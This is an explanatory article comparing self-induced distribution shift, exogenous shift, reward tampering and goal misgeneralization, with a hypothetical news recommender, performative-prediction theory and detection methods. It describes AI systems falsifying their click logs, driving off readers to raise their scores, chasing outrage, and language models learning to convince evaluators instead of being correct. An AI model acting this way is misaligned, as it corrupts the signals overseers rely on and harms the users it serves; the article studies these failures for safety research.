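# Self-induced distribution shift compared with exogenous shift, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization

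## The four failures and the terms needed to compare them

Self-induced distribution shift happens when a machine-learning system's own outputs or behaviour change the data the system later encounters. Researchers study it alongside three other ways a system that did well in training can go wrong in use. In exogenous shift, the data would have changed even if nobody had deployed the system. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the process that measures its success. In goal misgeneralization, the system competently pursues a goal that fitted correct feedback in training but is not the one its designers intended. The four can look much alike from outside, but a repair that suits one can do harm in another. For example, retraining on fresh data is a sensible response to exogenous shift, but a poor one if the system has been corrupting that data.

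An invented news site can help tell the four failures apart. Whenever a reader opens the page, the site's recommender predicts which story they will click and puts it at the top. The recommender's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it knows. Its *reward* is the number it gets back, which here is 1 if the log shows a click and 0 if it doesn't. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward, and *deployment* is the policy's use on the public. Many real recommenders keep learning after deployment, which blurs the line between the two. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) handle such agents by picking a moment and counting everything the agent has experienced up to then as training data.

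### One recommender, four stories

A government calls a snap election, and a site's readers who used to open stories about football and recipes now open stories about tax. If x is the input, a reader paired with a story, and y is the outcome, click or no click, then the election has changed P(y given x), the chance that this reader clicks this story. This is usually called *concept shift*. If the campaign also brought thousands of new readers to the site, the mix of inputs P(x) would change too, which is *covariate shift*. The recommender had no part in either, so both are exogenous. Because the readers' new interests don't follow the old patterns, the recommender makes errors in no particular direction, and the click rate drops. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash predictor that learned from summer data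 and is then used on snowy roads.

In a version of the example without the election, the site has 1,000 readers who each visit once a day. Six hundred have steady habits, and 80% of them click what the system picks. The other 400 have changeable tastes and click 30% of the time. The site therefore gets 480 + 120 = 600 clicks a day, a rate of 60%. Then the system begins to lead with inflammatory stories, and 300 of the readers with changeable tastes stop visiting. If everyone who stays clicks as before, 700 visits bring 480 + 30 = 510 clicks, a rate of about 73%. The rate has risen by about 13 points, although the system predicts no individual reader any better than before and 90 fewer people click each day.

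This is self-induced covariate shift. Krueger and colleagues, who call it auto-induced distributional shift, study a similar recommender. They point out that it can raise its accuracy either by predicting better or by changing who its users are so that prediction gets easier. For news, they regard the second as a form of cheating. (Work on performative prediction, a related field, covers predictors that alter what they predict, and the term there is performative drift.) A system can also cause concept shift. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story later find it more accurate, and so presumably become more interested in such stories. Self-induced shift is not bad in itself. A device that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts, which is the desired effect.

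In the third example, the readers don't change, but the log becomes inaccurate. The recommender has some control over page layout, and one arrangement makes the page register a click whenever someone scrolls past the top story. Training favours that arrangement because it earns more reward. Soon the log shows 900 clicks a day, though readers made only 450. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term *reward process* for the machinery that has failed here: the reward function, the mechanism that collects data for it and, in many systems, some way for people to update it. They distinguish the *observed reward*, which the system receives, from the *intended reward*, which it would receive if the process measured what the designers meant. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by the system on the reward process.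 On this site, the rule "one point per logged click" is unchanged, but its input data are false. A system that rewrote the rule to give a point for every visit would also be tampering, but with the reward function instead of its input, and the formal model treats the two separately.

The last failure begins in training. A scandal ran for that whole year, and the most enraging story was nearly always the one a reader most wanted. Training produced a policy that picks the most enraging story. After the scandal fades, the system still skilfully finds whatever will most annoy each visitor, but visitors scroll past it, and the log correctly records that they didn't click. Every point the system earned in training was deserved, but "show what interests people" and "show outrage" would have earned the same points, because the training data held hardly any *distinguishing situations*, meaning situations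 in which the two goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous shift as a move from training in which the goals mostly agree to deployment made up mostly of distinguishing situations.

### Four questions

Four questions sort the stories. What changed? Did the learner cause it? Does observed reward still track intended reward? Is the system still competent?

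| Story | What changed? | Did the learner cause it? | Does observed reward still track intended reward? | Still competent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election (exogenous shift) | What readers click | No | Yes; both fall | Less than before |
| Lost readers (self-induced shift) | Which readers come | Yes | Visit by visit, yes; as an average, no | Yes |
| False clicks (reward tampering) | What the log records | Yes | No | Yes |
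| Outrage (goal misgeneralization) | What readers click | No | Yes; both fall | Yes, at the wrong goal |

The click rate rises in two of these cases and falls in the other two, so an editor who watched only that rate could not tell the two cases in each pair apart. To distinguish lost readers from false clicks, she has to check whether people really made the clicks in the log.

The election and outrage stories are harder to separate because their answers differ only in the last column. After the election, the recommender's errors show no consistent direction, while the outrage recommender is nearly perfect at a task nobody set it. The difference would be smaller if the election recommender kept reliably serving each reader what he liked in March. One could then describe it as competently pursuing an outdated goal, which would bring the story closer to misgeneralization. Under a definition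 that Shah and colleagues call provisional, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch.

The question about reward is hard to answer in practice. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) could answer it exactly because they built small artificial environments and gave each one a performance function that the agent can't see. They class a problem as one of specification if that function differs from the observed reward, and as one of robustness if the two agree. A news site has no such function, so somebody has to ask the readers, including the 300 who left.

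### Why one failure can carry several labels

Each row of the table has one label because the stories were written that way. In general, a failure can have more than one label, because the labels describe different things. "Exogenous" and "self-induced" describe the cause of a shift. "Tampering" means that the system has acted through the reward process. "Misgeneralization" describes how the behaviour a system learned relates to the feedback it had in training. Only "exogenous" and "self-induced" exclude each other, and only when applied to the same shift.

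So the false clicks are also a case of self-induced shift if the site trains tomorrow's policy on today's log, because the system has altered the data it will learn from. Krueger and colleagues list tampering with human-generated reward signals among the harms that could follow from badly managed incentives for self-induced shift. If readers lost their taste for outrage because the site had served them nothing else for a year, the answer to the second question changes for the outrage story, but its label stays the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that reward tampering can itself be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, presumably because "find stories people want" and "make the log show clicks" earn the same reward until the system finds a way to alter the log.

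Knowing which component changed isn't enough to choose the right label either. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by component: starting positions, the dynamics of the environment, rewards, observations, or the way the policy runs. In its example of a reward shift, the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target both drop from 10 points to 1. This changes the reward mechanism, but it isn't tampering because the agent didn't cause the change.

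### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

Shah and colleagues restate a scheme from Ortega and others that also classifies the failures, by comparing three objectives. The *ideal objective* is what the designers want, here that everyone who reads the site finds interesting stories. The *design objective* is what they build the system with, here logged clicks per visit. The *revealed objective* is whatever best describes what the system then does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives gives specification gaming, also called outer misalignment. A gap between the design and revealed objectives gives goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment.

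The outrage example falls in the gap between the design and revealed specifications. The lost readers belong in the gap between the ideal and design specifications, because an average over current readers leaves out those who have left, and Krueger and colleagues call this kind of issue a specification problem. The election need not open either gap, because the system has the right objective but has become bad at achieving it.

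False clicks fit this scheme less well. If the design objective is "entries in the log", the tampering system satisfies it, and the fault lies between the wish and the blueprint. If the objective is "clicks that readers make, which the log is there to record", the system has departed from the blueprint. Everitt and colleagues place their own work entirely on the outer side. But the choice between these two readings depends on what reward the designers would have given in a situation they never considered, and that question may have no answer. The scheme works best when a short program defines the reward and everyone agrees what reward the program would have given.

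The distinction between specification and generalization problems is still useful in practice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that their technical solutions tend to look very different, even though the failures often interact and make each other worse.

### Specification gaming and plain loss of competence

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game got points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it circled and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

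On the news site, this failure takes the form of misleading headlines. Readers click and regret it three seconds later, and the log correctly records a click. The first of the four questions is enough to set this case apart, because nothing has changed. The readers are the same, the log is sound, the system is competent, and observed reward never tracked intended reward for misleading headlines. The training feedback was wrong from the first day, because the site gave a point for a story the reader regretted. In the outrage case, the feedback was right, but there was too little of it to rule out the rival goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which feedback on language models' answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

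The literature uses "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "reward tampering" inconsistently. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming broadly enough to include reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues first say that tampering excludes gaming of a reward function, but later describe tampering with the function's input as a type of gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses reward hacking for what a model learns to exploit in training, and deployment-time specification gaming for flaws it later exploits in a task. According to *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), work on language models uses "reward hacking" for a broader family that also includes goal misgeneralization. For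 comparing failures, it is more useful to define specification gaming narrowly, as scoring well on a flawed objective in an unintended way without altering the reward process.

A plain loss of competence is easier to recognise than goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flip its view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully avoids every obstacle and follows that partner, losing points throughout. Both are failures to generalize, but only following the wrong partner is goal misgeneralization. It also scores worse, ending well below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. The news site would suffer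 a loss of competence if a software update scrambled its reader records so that the recommender treated postcodes as ages. Its recommendations would become effectively random and would not fit any goal, intended or unintended.

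## How exogenous shift differs from self-induced shift

Combining two examples from Krueger and colleagues, the snowy roads and the collision warnings, shows how an exogenous shift and a self-induced one can cancel out. Suppose a town counts 100 crashes in a summer month, installs a warning system in autumn, and counts 100 again in a winter month. If the snow alone would have raised the count to 150, then the exogenous shift (the snow) added 50 crashes and the self-induced shift (the warnings) removed 50.

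The causal test is whether the distribution would have changed without the learner. The right comparison for the winter count is therefore the count for the same winter without warnings, not the count from the summer before. This makes the test hard to apply, because no one can observe the same winter both with and without warnings.

Knowing which part of the data distribution changed doesn't reveal the cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples. An ageing population changes which patients arrive, and therefore P(x), without any model being involved. A triage system that alters when patients come in also changes P(x), but here the model is the cause. Models can also cause concept shift. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the prediction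 wrong. A prediction of death can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment and the patient then dies.

### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) represents the learner's influence as a single function, the distribution map D(θ). This function gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. When people react to the model, D(θ) varies with θ.

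Perdomo and colleagues build one such map for a simulation of credit scoring. They start from real loan data that records who defaulted, along with features such as monthly income and the number of open credit lines. Each simulated applicant then changes the features that are easy to change, in the direction that lowers their predicted risk and in proportion to the weight the bank's model gives each feature. These changes don't affect whether the applicant defaults. D(θ) therefore contains the same borrowers with altered features, and applicants with a given set of features no longer default at the same rate as before.

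The map can represent only one cause of shift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction* that data may change over time for many reasons and that the framework covers only the effect of deploying a model. The causal test can therefore be restated in terms of the map. If a bank changes its model and the applications change in response, the bank has moved to another point on the same map. A recession changes the map itself, so the bank would see different data even if it kept its old model.

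The basic map also has no memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that in this map the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. The news site from the earlier example breaks this assumption if the 300 readers who left don't come back when the site restores the old recommender. Researchers have extended the framework to such cases by letting the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, but the simple version is enough to show what goes wrong with retraining.

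### Retraining, stability and optimality

The usual response to distribution shift of any kind is to train on recent data, deploy the result and repeat. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss, a measure of error, that model θ has on data from distribution D. If the model in use at round t has parameters θₜ, retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

Each retrained model is the best one for the data its predecessor produced. One round of retraining is enough after a single exogenous shift that the model has no influence on, because the data don't change when the new model is deployed. When the shift is self-induced, deploying the new model changes the data again.

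Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each model's risk is measured on the data that model would produce. The stable and optimal models coincide when D(θ) doesn't vary with θ, but otherwise they usually differ.

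Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea that a published prediction can still come true to a dispute among economists. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast can exist. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then a graph of the outcome each forecast would cause must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

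However, a forecast can come true and still be a bad one to publish. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model collects never give a reason to change it, even if another model would have a lower loss. For example, if doctors withdraw treatment from everyone the mortality model predicts will die, the deaths confirm the predictions, so retraining doesn't correct the model.

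### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stability and optimality come apart. Each coin carries a mark x, which is +1 or −1, and y = 1 means heads. A forecaster sees the mark and announces a probability of heads equal to 1/2 + θx. The true probability is

P(y = 1 given x) = 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x.

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the outcome follows the forecast. Forecasts affect people, though not real coins. For example, "heads" could mean that a visitor watches a video on a site that places videos more prominently when it expects people to watch them. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

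With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a forecaster that starts at θ = 0 announces 50% for every coin. The data then show a slope of 0.2, meaning coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time and coins marked −1 land heads 30% of the time. The best θ equals the slope of the data, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Its value moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

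| θ | Forecast of heads when x = +1 | Actual frequency of heads when x = +1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3, and its forecasts are wrong on average. For example, the forecast is 83.3% for coins that land heads 76.7% of the time. Its loss is still lower than the stable forecast's, because a more extreme forecast makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The loss is the coin's unpredictability plus the squared gap between forecast and frequency. These are 0.1875 and 0 at the stable point, and 0.1789 and 0.0044 at the optimum.

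Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between *learning*, which means fitting the current data better, and *steering*, which means moving the data somewhere easier to predict. Suppose the forecaster is at the stable 0.25 and considers switching to 1/3. On the data already collected, the switch raises the average loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944. But deploying the new forecast changes how the coins land, which lowers the loss by 0.0111, for a net reduction of about 0.004. An analyst who tests candidate models only on stored data will miss this improvement.

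Retraining doesn't find the optimum either, and it would move a forecaster that started there away from it. At the optimum, θ = 1/3, the data have a slope of 0.267, so the next round moves θ to 0.267, and later rounds take it back to 0.25. Retraining as defined here doesn't reward a model for its effect on the data. Other training methods can, and whether they do depends on incentives.

A forecast can also push outcomes away from what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then fill. If ε is −0.2 instead of 0.2, retraining overshoots and then settles, moving from 0 to 0.20, 0.16 and 0.168 before converging on about 0.167. The optimum is now lower than the stable forecast, at about 0.143, because a strong forecast pushes the coins back towards fifty-fifty.

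For the coin, a formula is enough to determine both stability and optimality. In practice, stability is much easier to establish. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one can check it with data from a single model, by retraining on those data and seeing whether the same model comes back. Establishing that a model is optimal requires knowing how every other model would have performed on the data that model would have caused. This requires either deploying the other models or having a good theory of how people respond.

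### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable model if three conditions hold. The loss must be *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upward by at least some amount γ. It must also be *smooth*, so that a change in the data or the parameters changes the gradient of the loss by at most β times as much. Finally, the distribution map must be *ε-sensitive*, meaning that if two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. They measure the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability.

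Retraining converges whenever ε is less than γ/β, because each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. More curvature in the loss makes this factor smaller, and a larger shift in response to each new model makes it larger. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence when ε is below 1. With ε at 0.2, every round leaves a fifth of the distance, which goes from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

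Perdomo and colleagues also bound how far a stable model can be from an optimal one when the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too sharply with the data. The bound is proportional to ε, so the two models are close when the model's influence on the data is weak. The bound can be loose. In the coin example it is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In another example from the same paper, the forecast is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 when θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who starts at 0 sees only ones and retrains to 1, then sees only zeros and retrains to 0, and repeats this cycle forever. Each of these forecasts is as wrong as possible. No stable forecast exists, because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at θ = 1/2 and never equals the forecast. Retraining can also fail when the map is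 smooth. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a convex but not strongly convex loss in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1, however weak the model's influence is.

Such jumps are common when people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. Doctors who treat every patient above a certain risk create the same problem. The classic theorem therefore leaves out many settings where predictions matter most.

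Farina and Perdomo's own result needs no assumption about the distribution map, but its solution is a mixture of models rather than a single one. For each prediction, the learner picks one of the models at random. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. They show that an equal mixture of all the models deployed so far becomes stable over time if the learner uses a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model in small steps, is such an algorithm when the loss is convex.

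Mixing helps with the forecast that flipped between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.49 half of the time and 0.50 the other half. Half of the outcomes are then ones and half are zeros, and the average loss is 0.255. The best single forecast for those outcomes is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is within about 0.005 of being stable. An equal mix of 0 and 1 would not work, because its loss is 1 on the same split of outcomes.

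According to Farina and Perdomo, randomizing also avoids a computational obstacle that Anagnostides and colleagues found in 2026. When the model's influence is strong, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard even if one exists, meaning that nobody knows how to do it efficiently in general. But the original mixture method may take a great many deployments, and a large platform might manage only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an algorithm for convex losses that needs far fewer, with the number growing roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required. The paper also shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture it finds gives a single stable model.

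Ordinary retraining can also converge when the model strongly influences outcomes, if training penalizes large predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers outcomes that depend partly on the model's predictions and partly on a *stable signal*, such as the quality of a video, which the model can't affect. Suppose the signal is 0.2 and the model's influence is 1.5, so that each extra minute of predicted watch time produces an extra minute and a half of real watching. Without a penalty, the predictions go from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95, and keep growing. With a penalty equal in weight to the squared error, they go from 0 to 0.1 and 0.175, and converge to 0.4.

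The penalized model ranks the videos correctly but gets the number of minutes wrong. Hardt gives the example of a site where 90% of a click comes from the display ranking and 10% from quality, and repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. If the model's influence is 0.9 and there is no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing half takes about seven rounds. Settling on quality also depends on the assumption that part of the outcome is beyond the model's influence.

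Retraining works differently on the two kinds of shift. After an exogenous change, it fits the model to a new fact about the world. After a self-induced change, retraining may well settle on a stable model, but that model doesn't separate its own influence from other facts about the world. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate when it predicts a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely. Retraining would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would not show how many of those borrowers would have repaid a loan at a lower rate.

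### Two explanations for the same measurement

Suppose the forecaster of the coins doesn't know μ or ε. With θ = 0, she measures a slope of 0.20. She retrains, deploys θ = 0.20, and then measures 0.24. The forecast may have had no effect, with μ rising from 0.20 to 0.24 for other reasons, or μ may have stayed at 0.20 while the forecast added 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. Any mixture of the two that adds up to 0.04 fits just as well. More flips of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.24 more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

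She can separate the explanations by deploying θ = 0 again.

| Explanation | First slope, with θ = 0 | Slope with θ = 0.20 | Slope after returning to θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ rose by 0.04, ε = 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| μ unchanged, ε = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| μ rose by 0.02, ε = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hardt proves that if the environment doesn't change, two successive retraining updates are enough to work out the strength of the feedback. The forecaster's first two updates moved θ by 0.20 and then by 0.04, and the ratio of the second step to the first is 0.2, which equals ε. But she would have seen the same two steps if ε were zero and μ had risen. Hardt notes that when the environment changes, the ratio isolates the feedback only if one knows something about how it changes.

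A third update would help a little. If the coins had changed by themselves and then stopped, the slope would stay at 0.24, whereas feedback would take it to 0.248. The forecaster would need about 12,000 flips to make that difference twice the standard error. It could learn the forecast's effect with fewer flips by deliberately going back to θ = 0 for a while. That forecast is worse, but it produces a difference of 0.04, five times as large, so about 480 flips would be enough.

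Going back to the earlier forecast only works cleanly if μ doesn't move again during the experiment. If it might, the forecaster can use both forecasts at once and assign coins to them at random, so that any outside change affects both groups. Random assignment requires that the groups not affect each other, however. Drivers with and without a navigation service violate this requirement because they share the same roads, so congestion caused by one group slows down the other.

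The other assumption is that the model's effects end when the model is removed. If the news site restores its old recommender and the 300 lost readers stay away, the data will look the same as if they had left for reasons unrelated to the site. So a change that reverses when the old model is restored is good evidence of self-induced shift, but one that persists could be either exogenous or a lasting effect of the newer model.

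### CheckerBoard detection

A single return to an old model could coincide with an outside change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method for detecting self-induced shift in a stream of cases. It makes such a coincidence less likely by intervening repeatedly on a fixed schedule.

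A checkerboard pattern temporarily replaces the model's predictions. It splits the range of one input feature into regions and gives every case in a region the same prediction, for example 1 for values below zero and 0 for values above. These predictions don't depend on the correct answers. They swap after every trial, which is a fixed number of cases. In the standard experiments a trial lasts 1,000 cases, so a stream of 100,000 cases contains 100 trials.

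Suppose that predicting 1 attracts more cases of class 1, as approving one kind of loan might attract more applications for it. Then during each trial, cases of class 1 should become denser wherever the board predicts 1, and this growth should switch sides whenever the predictions swap. There is no reason to expect an outside change to coincide with these swaps.

Gower-Winter and colleagues look for this pattern by comparing the first 100 cases of every trial with the last 100. For each class, they record the change in density of correctly predicted cases and, separately, of incorrectly predicted cases. After the whole stream has passed, they compare the two sets of changes with a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether those from one set tend to rank higher. They count a p-value below 0.01 as a detection.

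They tested the method on artificial streams with adjustable feedback strength, running each setting 50 times. Each stream drew its cases from 200 clusters, 100 per class. Whenever a prediction matched the target for a cluster's class, that cluster became slightly more likely to supply later cases. Longer trials gave more detections because the feedback had more time to build up before the predictions swapped. In another experiment, successful predictions made similar cases rarer. There, the method detected the strongest feedback in 94% of runs and feedback a tenth as strong in all runs. It detected feedback a hundredth as strong in half of the runs and a thousandth as strong in only 4%, below its 10% false alarm rate without feedback.

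Gower-Winter and colleagues found false detection rates between 0 and 20% across all their experiments. They consider this low, and note that often only one of the two classes triggered the detection. But they had set the threshold at 0.01, and a test whose assumptions held would give a false detection for each class in about one in a hundred runs. An operator who gets a detection should probably repeat the experiment before rebuilding anything.

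Unlike ordinary drift detection, the method has some ability to ignore exogenous change. To imitate sudden outside shifts, Gower-Winter and colleagues moved every cluster to a new random position several times during a stream. The detector raised few false alarms and still detected feedback when it was present, although its detection rate fell sharply once the sudden changes came more often than the trials. Gradual movement of the clusters did even less harm in the main experiments, but they describe how it could cause errors. If a group of cases drifts from one region of the board into the other within a trial, the density changes just as it would under feedback, and the detector may report an effect that isn't there or miss one that is. The trial length therefore has to suit the pace of outside changes, which an operator may not know.

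They compared the checkerboard with two established detectors, ADWIN and DDM. When ADWIN, which monitors the input features, ran alongside a classifier that was causing the shift, it detected the shift more reliably than the checkerboard did. However, ADWIN can't identify the cause of a shift and would respond to an exogenous one as well. DDM, which monitors the error rate, found none of the self-induced shifts, because the feedback in these experiments could make the classifier's errors rarer. Feedback also lowers the loss in the coin example. When the forecaster deploys θ = 0.20, her stored data lead her to expect a loss of 0.21, but the actual loss is 0.194, so an alarm that sounds only when performance gets worse would miss the shift.

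Detection also depends on timing. When Gower-Winter and colleagues let a live classifier that caused its own feedback handle a random quarter of the cases, the checkerboard's detection rate fell from 100% to 58%. When the classifier handled half, the rate was 4%. The classifier had pushed the stream towards a stable state, where the distribution stopped moving. Likewise, at the coin's stable point the slope is 0.25 in every round. The forecast accounts for 0.05 of that, but there is no drift to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest giving the checkerboard all the cases at first and gradually handing them over to the model.

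For lack of real data with known self-induced shift, the method was tested on three existing datasets with simulated feedback added. It did almost perfectly on water quality records and loan applications, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed at every feedback strength on credit-card transactions, where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. It also isn't clear how the simulated strengths correspond to anything outside the simulation.

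The main drawback of the experiment is that about half of the board's predictions are wrong whatever the truth is, or some 50,000 in a stream of 100,000, because the board gives every region one answer in half of the trials and the other answer in the rest. A news site could probably show some of its visitors arbitrary stories for a week without doing much harm. With the mortality model, the same experiment would mean giving doctors prognoses that have nothing to do with the patient, and doctors may withdraw treatment because of them. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that somebody would have to develop another method for cases where deliberate misclassification is infeasible or unethical.

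## When a learner gains by changing its own inputs

The coin forecaster's predictions change how the coins land, but retraining doesn't reward her for that effect, so it never moves her to the more extreme forecast that would lower her loss.

A system can cause a shift that makes its own performance worse. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because doctors were already treating them more aggressively. If doctors relied on the prediction and treated them less aggressively, more of them would become seriously ill and the predictions would turn out wrong. The model would have caused that shift, but training for accuracy wouldn't push it to do so.

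### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues use several terms to distinguish causing a shift from learning to profit from one. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. Training *reveals* the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive stays *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it shows the behaviour.

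On the news site, there is an incentive to drive off readers with changeable tastes, because losing them raises the click rate. If training scores each recommendation only by whether that reader clicks on that visit, the incentive stays hidden, because the score doesn't include the effect of today's inflammatory story on next month's readership. The site could instead run twenty versions of the recommender for a month, each with its own readers, and keep the versions with the best click rates. This selection can reveal the incentive, because the monthly rate includes the effect of losing readers. The recommender still might not drive readers away. Predicting which stories would do so may be too hard, or the site may gain more from some other change, such as shifting the interests of the readers who stay.

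This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A recommender that keeps its readers may have no incentive to drive them away, or it may not have had enough data to learn how.

Researchers routinely hide incentives from learners. A supervised learner could get a perfect test score by memorizing the test answers, so researchers keep the test set away from it. Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which can still happen by accident. It also differs from rewarding the opposite behaviour. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes over one with an incentive to keep those tastes fixed, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments.

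### Where designers want the influence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers want the system to influence its future inputs. Training looks for a policy with a high total reward

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A chess program that gives up a pawn to reach a stronger position is changing the positions it will face later, and nobody objects.

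Supervised learning is based on the assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, predictions can't affect later examples, so the learner has no incentive to change its own inputs. A recommender that keeps learning from its own users violates the assumption while using the same algorithms, so it can have this incentive even if nobody planned for it.

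Setting γ to 0 removes every term except the current reward, which makes the learner *myopic*. A shift can only improve later performance, so a myopic learner should have no incentive to cause one. Krueger and colleagues devised two small tests of whether this works in practice. In both, a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes if it doesn't make that trade. The tests are simple enough that a learner that passes probably hasn't just failed to discover the trade.

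### The supervised test

The learner has no inputs. At each step it predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with a mean of 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is 0 if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, and σ² otherwise. The loss is the squared error.

For the current step, the best prediction is 0 for both numbers. Predicting some other value c for y₂ adds c² to the expected loss, so a prediction just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25. That prediction also makes y₁ certain to be 0 on the next step, which lowers the expected loss there by σ². Over the two steps, it therefore reduces the total expected loss whenever σ² is more than 0.25.

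If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ has an average loss of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. If σ² were only 0.1, that prediction would raise the average loss from 1.1 to about 1.25, so the learner would have no incentive to make it.

A learner that follows the gradient of its current loss shouldn't learn to influence the variance of the next y₁. The gradient pulls both predictions towards 0 and has no term for that variance.

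### The prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The reinforcement learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the test, the agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
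|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

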